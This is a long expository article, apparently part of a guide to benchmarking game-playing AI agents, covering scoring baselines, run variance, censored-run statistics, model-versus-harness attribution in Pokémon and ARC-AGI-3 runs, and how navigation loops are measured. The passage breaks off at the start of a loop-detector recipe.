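Testing a leading model on the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops the agent on any level where it has used five times the human number of actions. The agent in the report's example would stop at 50 actions and score zero, instead of finishing at 100 and scoring 1%. With this limit, the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

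The human baseline comes from tests in which ten members of the public try each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the upper median, which is the third-best player if four or five completed it. The ranking excludes people who gave up. They would probably have needed more actions than those who finished, so the baseline is likely to be harder to match than a typical person's performance.

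The same formula can measure something different with another baseline. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar squared ratio to a set of mazes, but instead of a human count it uses 70% of the maximum permitted steps, which it calls a pragmatic threshold. A perfect score on this measure therefore doesn't show how an agent compares with people.

### Raising the difficulty

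In some games, evaluators can also separate agents that finish by raising the difficulty. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which the player climbs a tower, fights with a deck of cards and improves the deck along the way. A player who dies starts again from the bottom. The difficulty settings, called Ascension levels, run from 0 to 20 in the original and from 0 to 10 in the sequel. Each level adds a handicap to those of the levels below it, and *AgenticSTS* (2026) notes that these handicaps change which strategies make sense.

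Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb has models play a game and its sequel by operating a computer, including clicking the right things on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the original at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17%, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, and the other models won almost none. Astra won 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the original's hardest setting and about 95% at the sequel's.

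*AlphaDefect* (2026) defines the hardest setting in the original game as Ascension 20 plus a victory over an extra final boss, the Heart. It also cites another benchmark, SpireBench, in which the leading models matched the average human at Ascension 20 but remained far behind experts. Much the same ability can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on whether models are compared with average players or experts.

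The game's difficulty has to match the agents under test. At the base setting, several models win over 90% of runs, so win rate barely separates them. At the hardest setting, most models win almost no runs, and win rate doesn't distinguish those that came close from those that didn't. *AgenticSTS* addresses this by giving partial credit for defeats. A win scores 100, and a defeat scores the floor number reached plus 17⅓ points for each boss beaten, so an agent that dies on floor 20 after beating one boss scores about 37.

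*AgenticSTS* also runs a ladder, in which the agent moves up one level after a win and tries again after a defeat. The highest level reached is easy to understand, but it depends on how many attempts the agent gets. An agent with a 20% chance of winning at some level needs five attempts on average to pass it, so ladder results should be reported with the number of attempts.

### How much the same agent varies

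Claude Sonnet 4.5's PokéAgent runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes, even though the model, harness and route were the same each time. Sonnet's fastest run took 2.7 times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average, and its slowest took 8.6 times as long, so an evaluator with only one run of Sonnet could have published either figure.

Some variation comes from the game, because Pokémon battles involve chance, and some from the model, which normally picks its words partly at random. These differences can grow over a long game. For example, a lost battle sends the character back to an earlier town, and the agent then faces different decisions than it would have after a win. The gap between the fastest and slowest run also tends to widen with more runs, so a range is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

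Win rates have the same problem. Mantell and Stewart don't give the number of runs behind GPT-6.1 Sol's 20% and GPT-6 Astra's 17%. If each model had played 100 runs, two equally good models would typically differ by about five percentage points by chance, so a three-point gap would be almost no evidence that one is better. Each model would need about 1,300 runs for a gap that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. But the fall from 98% to 17% between the easiest and hardest settings would be clear from very few runs.

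*Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a specialist engine that trained on about 13.8 million games of Slay the Spire over a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games with one character at the original game's hardest setting. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 83% to 94%, far above the language models' 20%. The interval includes the estimate for top humans, so these results don't show that the engine is better than they are.

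Running more games reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove differences in how evaluators set up the test. Spire Mentor, a program that searches through possible moves in Slay the Spire 2, reportedly won 14.0% of 2,500 games at the hardest setting. When *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) tested it in another set-up, it won 8.8% of 2,000. Luck would very rarely produce a gap that large over this many games, so some difference between the set-ups probably explains it. The choice of character made a larger difference within the original test, where Spire Mentor won 27.2% of its games with its best character and 5.6% with its worst.

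Short contests make large samples practical. The PokéAgent organisers required at least 250 battles before rating an agent by their preferred method, and their finals ran to as many as 99 battles. They set no comparable minimum for the speedrun, where 250 runs at Sonnet 4.5's fastest pace would take more than two months of continuous play.

Headlines about long games tend to report single wins. A single win proves that the agent can win, which is a substantial result for a game like NetHack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the agent wins. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, but an agent that wins only one game in ten would also get at least one win in three attempts 27% of the time. A small number of failures leaves just as much uncertainty about the success rate. An agent that fails all five of its attempts could still have a true success rate of 45%, since an agent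 with that rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Runs that stop early

Evaluators often stop long runs at a limit on steps, time or money. If a run hits the limit before it reaches a milestone, the evaluator knows only that the milestone takes more than the limit allowed. Statisticians call such a run censored. In SpeedrunBench, the model Kimi K3 stalled around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, so it has no recorded time for the first badge, and an average of badge times would leave it out.

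Leaving out runs that hit the limit before reaching a milestone makes an agent look faster than it is, because slow runs are the most likely to hit the limit. In an invented example, three of an agent's five runs reach a milestone, at 10,000, 14,000 and 30,000 steps, and the other two stop before reaching it, at 20,000 and 40,000. The three successful runs average 18,000 steps, but both of the others had already gone further than that without reaching the milestone. Counting those two as if they had reached it when they stopped raises the average to 22,800, which is still too low because both needed more steps.

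The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, handles this better. At each step count where a run reaches the milestone, it takes the number of runs still going and works out what fraction of them did not reach it there. Multiplying these fractions together gives an estimate of the share of runs that have yet to reach the milestone:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) over all *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

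Here *t*ᵢ is a step count at which at least one run reached the milestone, *d*ᵢ is the number that reached it then, and *n*ᵢ is the number still going just before. For the invented agent, the calculation goes like this:

| Steps | Event | Runs still going just before | Estimated share yet to reach the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One run reaches it | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 14,000 | One run reaches it | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
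| 20,000 | One run stops short | 3 | 60% |
| 30,000 | One run reaches it | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 40,000 | One run stops short | 1 | 30% |

The run that stopped at 20,000 steps is included in the first two fractions, because it was still going at those points, but not in the third. The median is 30,000 steps, the first point at which the share falls to half or less. This is two thirds higher than the average for the runs that finished.

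An evaluator who wants an average can take the area under this curve up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 40,000 steps, the area is 25,800, which estimates the average number of steps a run takes before it reaches the milestone or hits the limit. This average can be calculated even when fewer than half the runs succeed and there is no median.

Neither number is precise, because there are only five runs, even though the method handles the censored runs correctly. For example, if the run that took 30,000 steps had taken 50,000, the median would also have been 50,000.

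It also assumes that runs are cut off for reasons unrelated to how they are going, as with a fixed limit of 40,000 steps. If an operator ends a run because the agent looks hopelessly stuck, the method treats that run as if it had the same prospects as those that continued, and so underestimates how long agents take. A spending limit can cause a similar bias if agents use more tokens per step when they are stuck.

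A NetHack character that dies at step 20,000 will never reach the next milestone, so its run is a failure, not a censored run. When estimating the share of runs that reach the milestone by a given step, the evaluator should keep the dead run in the count as one that never reaches it. In the invented example, if the run that ended at step 20,000 had ended in death, three runs instead of two would remain in the count at step 30,000, and the estimated share yet to reach the milestone would be 40% instead of 30%.

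## Separating the model from the harness

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue twice in 2025, first in 813 hours and then in 406.5. Between the two runs, Joel Zhang completed the harness and changed the prompt, and Google released a newer version of the model. We can't tell from the two totals how much each change reduced the time. Most comparisons between game-playing agents have the same problem, because every score depends on both the model and the harness.

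### What a harness can do for the model

Karten and colleagues describe harnesses along five dimensions: state representation, tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning. Each can reduce how much of the playing the model has to do itself.

State representation is the form in which the game reaches the model. If the harness sends only a screenshot, the model has to recognise the walls, doors and people in it. Providing a list of the tiles that the character can walk on removes much of that work.

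The harness gives the model tools for acting. A model that can only press buttons must plan its way to a door tile by tile. The PokéAgent organisers' harness includes A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route across a map, so the model only has to name a destination. Zhang's harness also has a pathfinder, but it is a second instance of Gemini prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm by reasoning alone, so it still depends on the model's spatial reasoning. According to Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro found routes of up to 150 actions with this tool, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find much simpler ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote most of the pathfinder's prompt, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

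A harness can take over memory too. One that logs every explored tile, for example, spares the model from deciding what to write down.

Feedback is any information that shows the agent whether an action or plan has worked. The simplest harness returns the next screen and lets the model judge. The PokéAgent harness adds one agent that checks whether an objective is really complete and another that compares the player's situation with accurate map data when the player is stuck.

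Fine-tuning, or further training on the task, fits awkwardly with the other four because it changes the model itself. The networks that won the PokéAgent speedrun had trained on the route beforehand, so they had little left to work out during the run.

The table shows how Karten and colleagues describe five harnesses as they stood around mid-2025. None of them used fine-tuning.

| Harness | State, besides the screen | Tools | Memory | Feedback |
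|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, team | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Result of each action |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, team, money, tile colours | Buttons, a minimap the model builds | Goal tracker, notepad | Varied |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Object positions, tile types, where the character can walk | Pathfinder, code, tools the model makes | Notepad, map markers, map | Varied |
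| General coding agents | Map, team, bag | Buttons, pathfinding, game state | Context window | Result of each action |
| PokéAgent | Map, team, bag | The same, plus memory, progress summaries and reflection | Knowledge base, recent actions | Separate agents review play |

Some of these entries are debatable. Karten and colleagues list the bag for the last two harnesses, although they write that the speedrun environment does not reveal items. They also describe the Claude, GPT and Gemini projects as having no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions, but Google describes a second Gemini criticising the play every 25 turns. The projects kept changing their harnesses, so any description applies to only one version.

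The five dimensions also have no obvious place for advice. The team Deepest, which used the fewest steps in the speedrun, gave its agent a guidebook that recommended a starting Pokémon and included pictures of the buildings it had to find. The guidebook does some of the agent's work of choosing where to go, whereas A* only finds a route once a destination has been chosen.

Extra help does not always improve an agent's play. When the PokéAgent organisers gave their agent access to Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse. It found contradictory information or followed advice meant for another version of the game, and the organisers left the wikis out of their baselines.

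### Why changing both hides the cause

Write *Y*(*m*, *h*) for the score of model *m* in harness *h*. Suppose a developer replaces an old model and harness, *m*₁ and *h*₁, with new ones, *m*₂ and *h*₂. The score changes by

*Y*(*m*₂, *h*₂) − *Y*(*m*₁, *h*₁)

To estimate how much of this change came from the model and how much from the harness, the developer also needs to score the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new harness.

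*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) has a real one. Its researchers tested 13 models on six games, all much shorter than Pokémon, and could switch parts of the harness on and off. One of the games is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a single wrong push can make a level impossible. The perception module reads the board from the game's own data and turns it into text such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent positions and moves, along with written lessons from earlier mistakes. These are average Sokoban scores over three runs:

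| Model | No modules | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no modules to o4-mini with the perception module raises the score from 0.0 to 5.3. If the model is changed first, the score rises by 1.3, and adding the module raises it by another 4.0. If the module is added first, the score rises by only 0.7, and changing the model raises it by another 4.6. The model therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain in the first order and almost nine tenths in the second.

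This happens because the two changes help each other. The new model alone is worth 1.3 and the new harness alone 0.7, which leaves

5.3 − 1.3 − 0.7 = 3.3

that appears only when they are combined. Statisticians call this an interaction, and no rule for splitting it between the two causes is obviously right. A plausible explanation is that o4-mini could plan the pushes but couldn't read the board reliably from a picture, so it needed the module before its planning was of any use. GPT-4o scored nothing either way. With three runs per cell these numbers are rough (o4-mini's 5.3 has a standard deviation of 2.1), but a developer who had only the first and last scores would not even know that there was an interaction to worry about.

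### When a harness rescues a model

Across all six games, 60% of the runs by models that accept images beat random play without the harness, while 86.7% of runs did with it. The gains were statistically significant in every game except Super Mario Bros.

The harness can change which model ranks first. In the puzzle game Candy Crush, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without a harness, 177, while OpenAI's o3 scored 106, slightly below random play. With the harness, o3 had the best score, 647, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 416, which also put it behind o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The o3 scores come from one run each, but an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

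A large improvement may still leave a model playing badly. In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, adding a memory module raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.6 to 98.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 57.8 to 102.5 and GPT-4o's from 70.4 to 107.0. Random play scores 100.4, so the module only brought these models up to about the level of random play. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 120.5 without the module and did not improve with it.

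The harness in *LMGAME-BENCH* also contains a second model, o3, which writes the lessons that the memory module gives to every player. In Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, o3 also describes the screen. A weaker model's score with the harness therefore partly reflects o3's abilities, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than if the modules were ordinary code.

### PokéAgent's partial grid

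Long games make a complete grid expensive. Karten and colleagues filled in parts of one for their Pokémon Emerald speedrun.

Without a harness, the vision-language models tested at the time completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. In the organisers' harness, models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the segment, reaching all 15 milestones.

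Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet used the same harness, so the large gap in speed between them must come from the models, including how quickly they respond and how well they happen to suit this harness. Another harness might narrow the gap or reverse it.

Karten and colleagues also tried three elaborate harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let a model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The organisers connected them to the game with tools for reading its state, pressing buttons and finding paths. The agents still lost track of the game over thousands of decisions. They often made wrong assumptions about what they had already done and couldn't work out where they stood in the sequence of milestones.

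This result narrows down what the organisers' harness added. A pathfinder and text about the game can't be enough, because the coding agents had both. They lacked a persistent knowledge base, a set of objectives and separate agents to check progress. Karten and colleagues emphasise long-term memory and detailed, regularly revised plans, which seems reasonable, but their comparison changes all these parts at once. Showing which part mattered most would require testing the harness with each part removed in turn.

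An older model can beat a newer one if it has a better harness. Deepest's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, finished in 2 hours 4 minutes, about 20 minutes faster than the average for the newer Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness. Someone who saw only the two times might easily have credited the faster one to the newer model. The agent's pathfinder could use only tiles the agent had already seen, so hidden map data doesn't explain the result, though the guidebook may. This compares a single competition run with an average.

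### How the Pokémon completions compare

The well-known full-game runs differ in model, harness and sometimes game, and their developers count progress in different units.

| Run | Main help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue, finished May 2025 | Labelled text map, critic, pathfinder; boulder-puzzle agent added late in the run | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue, second run in 2025 | The finished harness throughout | 406.5 hours |
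| GPT-5, Pokémon Red, August 2025 | Location, team and tile colours; self-built minimap; notes | 6,470 steps |
| Later Gemini run, Pokémon Blue, about March 2026 | No minimap or ready-made puzzle agents; the model could write its own pathfinding code | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Pokémon Red, May 2026 | Walkable tiles marked, notes, zoom tool, saved screenshots | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, Pokémon FireRed, June 2026 | Screenshots only, with no maps or navigation aids | Finished |
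| Jev, Pokémon Red, September 2026 | Game-memory data, pathfinding, lists of options, a guide, coaching from Claude Opus 5 | Finished in under a week |

Zhang built the first Gemini harness while the game was being streamed, and changed it as problems came up. For example, Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last dungeon, and was making slow progress on the others when Zhang added an agent just for boulder puzzles. Some viewers considered such interventions cheating. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes Zhang's reply that the interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and gave no walkthroughs. The nearest thing to a hint was telling Gemini that, because of a bug in the game, it had to speak twice to a character who drops a key.

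That's a fair defence of a development run, whose purpose was to find out what the model needed. But 813 hours is a poor baseline, because it includes the time Gemini spent stuck before the relevant tool existed. The second run started with everything Zhang had learned from the first, and Zhang didn't change the harness during it. It took half the time, even though it included the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that the first run had skipped. The number of actions fell further, from roughly 106,500 to 36,801, so the second run looks twice as good measured in hours and almost three times as good measured in actions.

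A cleaner test kept the harness and starting Pokémon the same and swapped the Gemini model. Google found that the choice of model strongly affected progress. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro but needed more actions to achieve its goals. The model and the harness therefore both mattered, though the two completed runs can't show how much each contributed.

GPT-5's 6,470 steps can't be compared directly with Gemini's 36,801 actions, because the harnesses differed and the units may have too. *Research Notes* describes an early attempt to reduce such differences by running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on code based on the Claude project's harness. It concludes that results in Pokémon Red depended heavily on the harness and its tools.

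Later runs are easier to interpret when the harness got weaker. If a new model gets less help than an old one and does at least as well, the harness is unlikely to explain the improvement. For example, in a run of about March 2026, a newer Gemini finished the game without the minimap, the prepared pathfinding and boulder agents, or the ready-made data about which tiles the character could cross, all of which the harness had previously provided. The model could still use programs to find paths, but it had to write them itself.

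Claude Opus 4.7's win is harder to attribute. The harness developer had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and had allowed longer sequences of button presses. But the harness also lacked the critic and visual hints that earlier versions had contained. The zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without it, whereas Opus 4.6 had failed to recognise them. This suggests that the model's vision had improved. Without a run of Opus 4.6 in the new harness, we can only guess how much the other changes contributed. The longer button sequences also make Opus 4.7's step count a bad measure of its improvement over earlier Claude models.

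Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness", while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. qingze, who reports the announcement in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, doubts that vision is the main ability behind the result. Unless the extra tools were holding the earlier models back, the improvement must come mostly from Fable 5 itself. The result also supersedes the March 2026 finding that a substantial harness was necessary for any progress. Fable 5 still needs some harness, since software has to take the screenshots and press the buttons.

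### Jev and the list of options

At the other extreme, TypeSafe AI's decision model Jev can't write text at all. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes it as taking in an unstructured situation and returning a structured decision with probabilities.

In Pokémon Red, the software around Jev read the game's memory, worked out paths and listed possible actions, and Jev picked one. Mathiesen writes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". This is a fair description of how the work was divided, although the sentence leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's employer, which sells software guides.

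The headline of Downing's report contrasts Jev's win in under a week with chatbots that "stalled for months". Jev is a new model that played in a very supportive harness, while the other models had weaker ones, so the comparison can't show that Jev is the better player. Opus 4.7 had to notice from the screen where it could go and remember why it was going there, while Jev's harness handled most of both tasks.

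One control could keep the guide, the pathfinder and the lists but replace Jev with a program that picks options at random. If every list contains three sensible actions and one useless one, random choices might get quite far, and only the improvement over that result should count as Jev's contribution. A second control could replace Jev with a general language model, to test the more interesting claim that a fast model built for decisions can choose from the lists as well as a general one.

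### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

A harness can greatly affect a model's score even when it supplies no knowledge of the game. In November 2026, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

The earlier GPT-6 Astra's two scores, one with only its own notes and one with its reasoning preserved between requests, seem to come from the same two setups. If so, they give another grid:

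| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Upgrading the model adds 7.6 points on the standard setup but only 0.1 on the adapted one, where the older model already scores close to the maximum. Switching from the standard setup to the adapted one adds 37.2 points for the older model and 29.7 for the newer. An evaluator who used only the adapted setup would conclude that the two models were equally good, but the standard setup alone would not show that both can get a nearly perfect score.

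The choice also affects comparisons with other companies' models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% but lower than its 100%. The 100% came from a different harness, so comparing it with the 79% would again change both the model and the harness.

Preserved reasoning helps the model very differently from Jev's guide. It contains only what the model has already worked out, so the model still has to discover the rules of each game, and calling the 100% score a harness trick would be too harsh. But ARC-AGI-3 also partly tests what an agent carries forward, and the adapted setup makes that part easier.

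### A common harness or the best one

One way to make scores comparable is to give every model the same simple harness. Companies then can't tune their own software to the game, so differences in scores are easier to trace to the models. This setup is also a reasonable test of how a model might cope with a new game for which nobody has built special tools.

However, no harness suits every model equally. A prompt or a way of trimming the history may work well for one company's models and handicap another's, which may have happened to OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3. *LMGAME-BENCH* found that scores could differ by more than a standard deviation between hand-tuned prompts. It used an automatic method to find the prompt for each game with the best average score across models, which reduced score variation in the game 2048 by 34% to 64%. This is a sensible compromise, but the prompt with the best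 average may not be the best for any particular model.

A harness can also be so minimal that it hides real differences between models. Seven of the ten models that played Sokoban without modules scored zero. With the harness, three of those seven scored above zero, and all three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The alternative is to let each developer enter the best system they can build. This is closer to how people use AI, since they normally give a model whatever tools help. It also better shows what is possible. In 2025, a test of bare models would have suggested that AI was far from finishing the opening of Pokémon Emerald, even though the same models could do it with the right software.

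A best-system test doesn't show how much work went into the software around the model, or whether the next game would need as much again. If a team spends months on a guidebook and a special agent for each puzzle, the system may play that one game very well, but we may learn little about its model. Reports of best-system results should therefore describe the tools, any game-specific advice and any changes made during the run.

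The two approaches can give different dates for the same achievement. An AI agent built with Gemini had finished an early Pokémon game by May 2025. Evidence that a language model could do it with fairly little help came about a year later, from the weaker Gemini harness and then from Claude. People who cite these games as evidence of AI progress often don't say which of the two they mean.

For a specific upgrade, such as the one from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, testing both models in both harnesses would settle more than either approach, and it wouldn't require whole games. An evaluator could save the game at the entrance to Victory Road, the dungeon where Opus 4.6 got stuck, and run each model from there several times in each harness. The results would apply only to that dungeon.

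## Navigation loops and ineffective movement

An agent that has stopped making progress is often still trying to move. In the simplest case, it pushes against an obstacle, such as a wall it mistakes for a doorway. It may also go back and forth between two places, for example by leaving a building, deciding it needs something inside and going back in. Or it may walk in a loop through a whole district without gaining anything.

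No single count separates all of these from useful movement. Suppose an agent makes twelve moves on a map made of tiles:

| Behaviour | Moves with no change of position | Distinct tiles occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes against a wall | 12 | 1 |
| Steps back and forth between two tiles | 0 | 2 |
| Walks three times round a ring of four tiles | 0 | 4 |
| Walks down a straight corridor | 0 | 13 |

Counting blocked moves identifies the first agent, but it doesn't distinguish the agent on the ring from the one in the corridor, because neither makes any blocked moves.

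### The tree outside the gym

In Pokémon Red, a small tree blocks the way to the fourth gym, and the player has to remove it with a move called Cut. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or some 8,000 reasoning steps, walking a large loop around the top of the gym in search of an open path. It also tried to cut through the gym's roof, because it had associated Cut with getting in.

At one point the tree was in plain view and Claude walked past it. Claude eventually gave up and moved on to another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

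The harness told Claude where it was, so a mistake about its position probably doesn't explain the loop. Claude overlooked the tree and kept assuming there was an open path when it planned routes. The long break may have helped by removing that assumption from its context, though one episode isn't enough to confirm this.

### Where loops come from

A loop can begin at any stage of the agent's cycle, including the first, when the agent interprets the image. *PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a 3D Pokémon game. GPT-5.4 saw a house beyond a gap between two pillars and decided to walk straight through, although a barrier was in the way. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to squeeze past a planter that left no room.

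An agent can also read the picture correctly but misjudge its own position. Karten and colleagues found that agents in their Pokémon Emerald speedrun were weak at working out their location, estimating how far an action would take them, and detecting their objective. They compare the missing ability to SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which robots use to build a map while tracking their position on it. This is the organisers' judgement from watching many agents, and they give no error rate.

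Such an error could cause a loop. Suppose a door is four tiles to the right and the agent estimates three. It walks three tiles, turns and pushes into the wall beside the door. If it misjudges the distance again, it may correct itself in the wrong direction and end up walking back and forth past the entrance.

An agent that perceives its surroundings correctly can still loop if it forgets where it has been. *DeLoop* (2026), which studies agents that call software tools, describes an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the search three times without marking anything, so it got the same server each time. A game agent that doesn't record which rooms it has searched can likewise keep going back to the same room.

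An agent that chooses routes poorly can move back and forth between two points, A and B, when two routes look almost equally good. At A, the route through B seems slightly shorter, but at B, the route through A does. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes this behavior in a navigation program that replans at every step, so it can occur without a language model.

Finally, an action may have an unexpected effect, as when Gemini spent four hours on a downhill road because its harness pressed the buttons too slowly. In the PokéAgent speedrun, the delay between an input and its result also varied. The agent from Hamburg PokéRunners, which came second in 1 hour 14 minutes 43 seconds, overshot or undershot its target and then made extra moves to correct the error. The team had trained a neural network by reinforcement learning and gave it exact coordinates, so the agent could detect a miss that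 an agent working only from screenshots might not notice.

A loop is harder to break when the agent's actions have no effect. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested a language model on a lockbox, a puzzle with interlocking joints. The model would try joints A, B and C, then return to the same sequence later. It eventually broke out, but often too late to solve the puzzle within its move limit. A failed attempt leaves the box unchanged, so the model's next observation gives it no new reason to try something else.

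### PokeGym's movement measures

PokeGym measures blocked movement directly. In its 114 tasks, set in the city of Pokémon Legends: Z-A, the agent has to travel somewhere, interact with a character or object, or locate a target. The model receives the screen from before its last action, the current view, and views to the left and right, but no coordinates. It chooses three actions at a time, each of which can be a move in one of four directions, a camera turn to the left or right, or a button press. The longest tasks allow 360 actions. Separate software reads the game's memory to check the outcome.

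The ineffective move rate, *I*, is the share of movement steps that leave the character exactly where it was. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of those ineffective steps that the agent follows immediately with an effective one. With *v* equal to 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, PokeGym's score is

score = 0.5*v* + 0.25*r* + 0.25(1 − *I*)

Take a failed episode in which 10% of the movement steps were ineffective and the agent recovered at once from 80% of them. Its score is

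0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.425

Failed episodes score at most 0.5 and successful ones at least 0.5, so the movement terms mainly affect how episodes with the same outcome rank against each other.

Zhang and colleagues use this score in GraphEvo, their method for improving an agent over repeated attempts at the same task. Between attempts, GraphEvo revises the image processing, the written advice and a set of ready-made action sequences, but leaves the model unchanged. A small neural network, trained on the scores of earlier attempts, predicts which revision is worth trying next.

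In the main results, GraphEvo raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 60.5% to 78.6% and lowered its ineffective move rate from 11.2% to 5.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 45.6% to 66.3%, and its ineffective move rate fell from 17.0% to 9.9%. Both models had practised on the tasks they were tested on, so the gains don't show that either would get stuck less often in an unfamiliar street.

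### What the measures miss

The agent on the four-tile ring has an ineffective move rate of zero. Its recovery rate is undefined because it has no ineffective moves to recover from. If the software treats the undefined rate as perfect recovery, the agent scores 0.5, the highest score a failed agent can get, even though it only walks in circles. If the software treats it as zero recovery, the agent scores 0.25.

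The recovery rate can also overstate how well an agent is doing when it is stuck at a wall. Such an agent might push forward, step back, step forward and push again for the whole episode. A third of its moves are ineffective, but an effective move follows each one, so its recovery rate is 100%. It scores about 0.417, almost the same as the agent in the worked example, even though it never gets more than one step from the wall.

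PokeGym's results show that success rate and ineffective move rate can vary separately. GPT-5.4 with GraphEvo completed 60.2% of its attempts, almost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol without it, but had half the ineffective move rate (5.6% against 11.2%). When the researchers removed image processing from GraphEvo, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 39.8% but its ineffective move rate rose only to 6.5%, so most of the additional failures must have involved something other than walking into walls.

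The ineffective rate also depends on how the harness groups actions. In an earlier test on navigation tasks, GPT-5.2 controlled the joystick directly, one action at a time. It failed to move on 45% of its movement steps but completed half the tasks. When it used ready-made movements in groups of three, the ineffective rate was 8%, but it completed 32% of the tasks. A group of three gives the character more chances to move at least a little, which may account for part of the difference in the ineffective rate. It is therefore safest to compare two agents' rates when they use the same controls.

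Adding the number of distinct places visited would reveal the ring and the agent at the wall. But it would be a poor target on its own, because an agent could raise it by wandering every street in the city without doing the task.

### Does the agent know that it is stuck?

The first version of the PokeGym paper, from April 2026, studied deadlocks, its term for an agent being physically stuck. It tested eight models on ten tasks, with three levels of detail in the instructions. Models succeeded less often on tasks where they made more ineffective moves, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.65. This fairly strong association doesn't establish that collisions made the agents fail, because a cluttered street could cause both the collisions and the failure.

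On tasks that combined navigation with other activities, GPT-5.2 made 1.6% ineffective moves when it succeeded and 9.3% when it failed, and its recovery rate dropped from 92% to 40%. But on pure navigation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ineffective rate was about the same in successful and failed runs (6.3% and 6.8%), and it recovered more often in the failed ones, so getting stuck on walls doesn't seem to explain why some of its runs failed.

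The researchers then compared each failed agent's written reasoning with its real movements, and sorted the failures into four types:

- In an unaware deadlock, the agent is stuck but its reasoning describes a clear path or a plan that is working.
- In an aware deadlock, it recognises that it is stuck, but its attempts to escape fail.
- A lost agent moves freely and never finds the target.
- In an execution failure, it sees the target but can't finish the job, for instance because it presses the button from too far away.

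Unaware deadlocks were the most common type for the open-weight Qwen models, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly had aware ones. Execution failures were common for every model. GPT-5.2 assigned these labels, including for its own episodes. On 100 episodes that people also labelled, its F1 score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to support a broad contrast between models, but small differences in the percentages could easily come from labelling errors.

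The April paper concluded that recovering from deadlocks, rather than high-level planning, was the main bottleneck. Its evidence doesn't fully support this, because execution failures were so common. The current version, from December 2026, calls visual grounding (connecting what is in the image to the task) the most critical bottleneck, because removing the image processing hurt performance the most.

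### Building a loop detector

Detecting circuits as well as collisions requires a record of where the agent has been. A basic detector works like this:

1. After each action, record the character's position, including which map it is on, along with its inventory, completed objectives and any obstacles it has removed.
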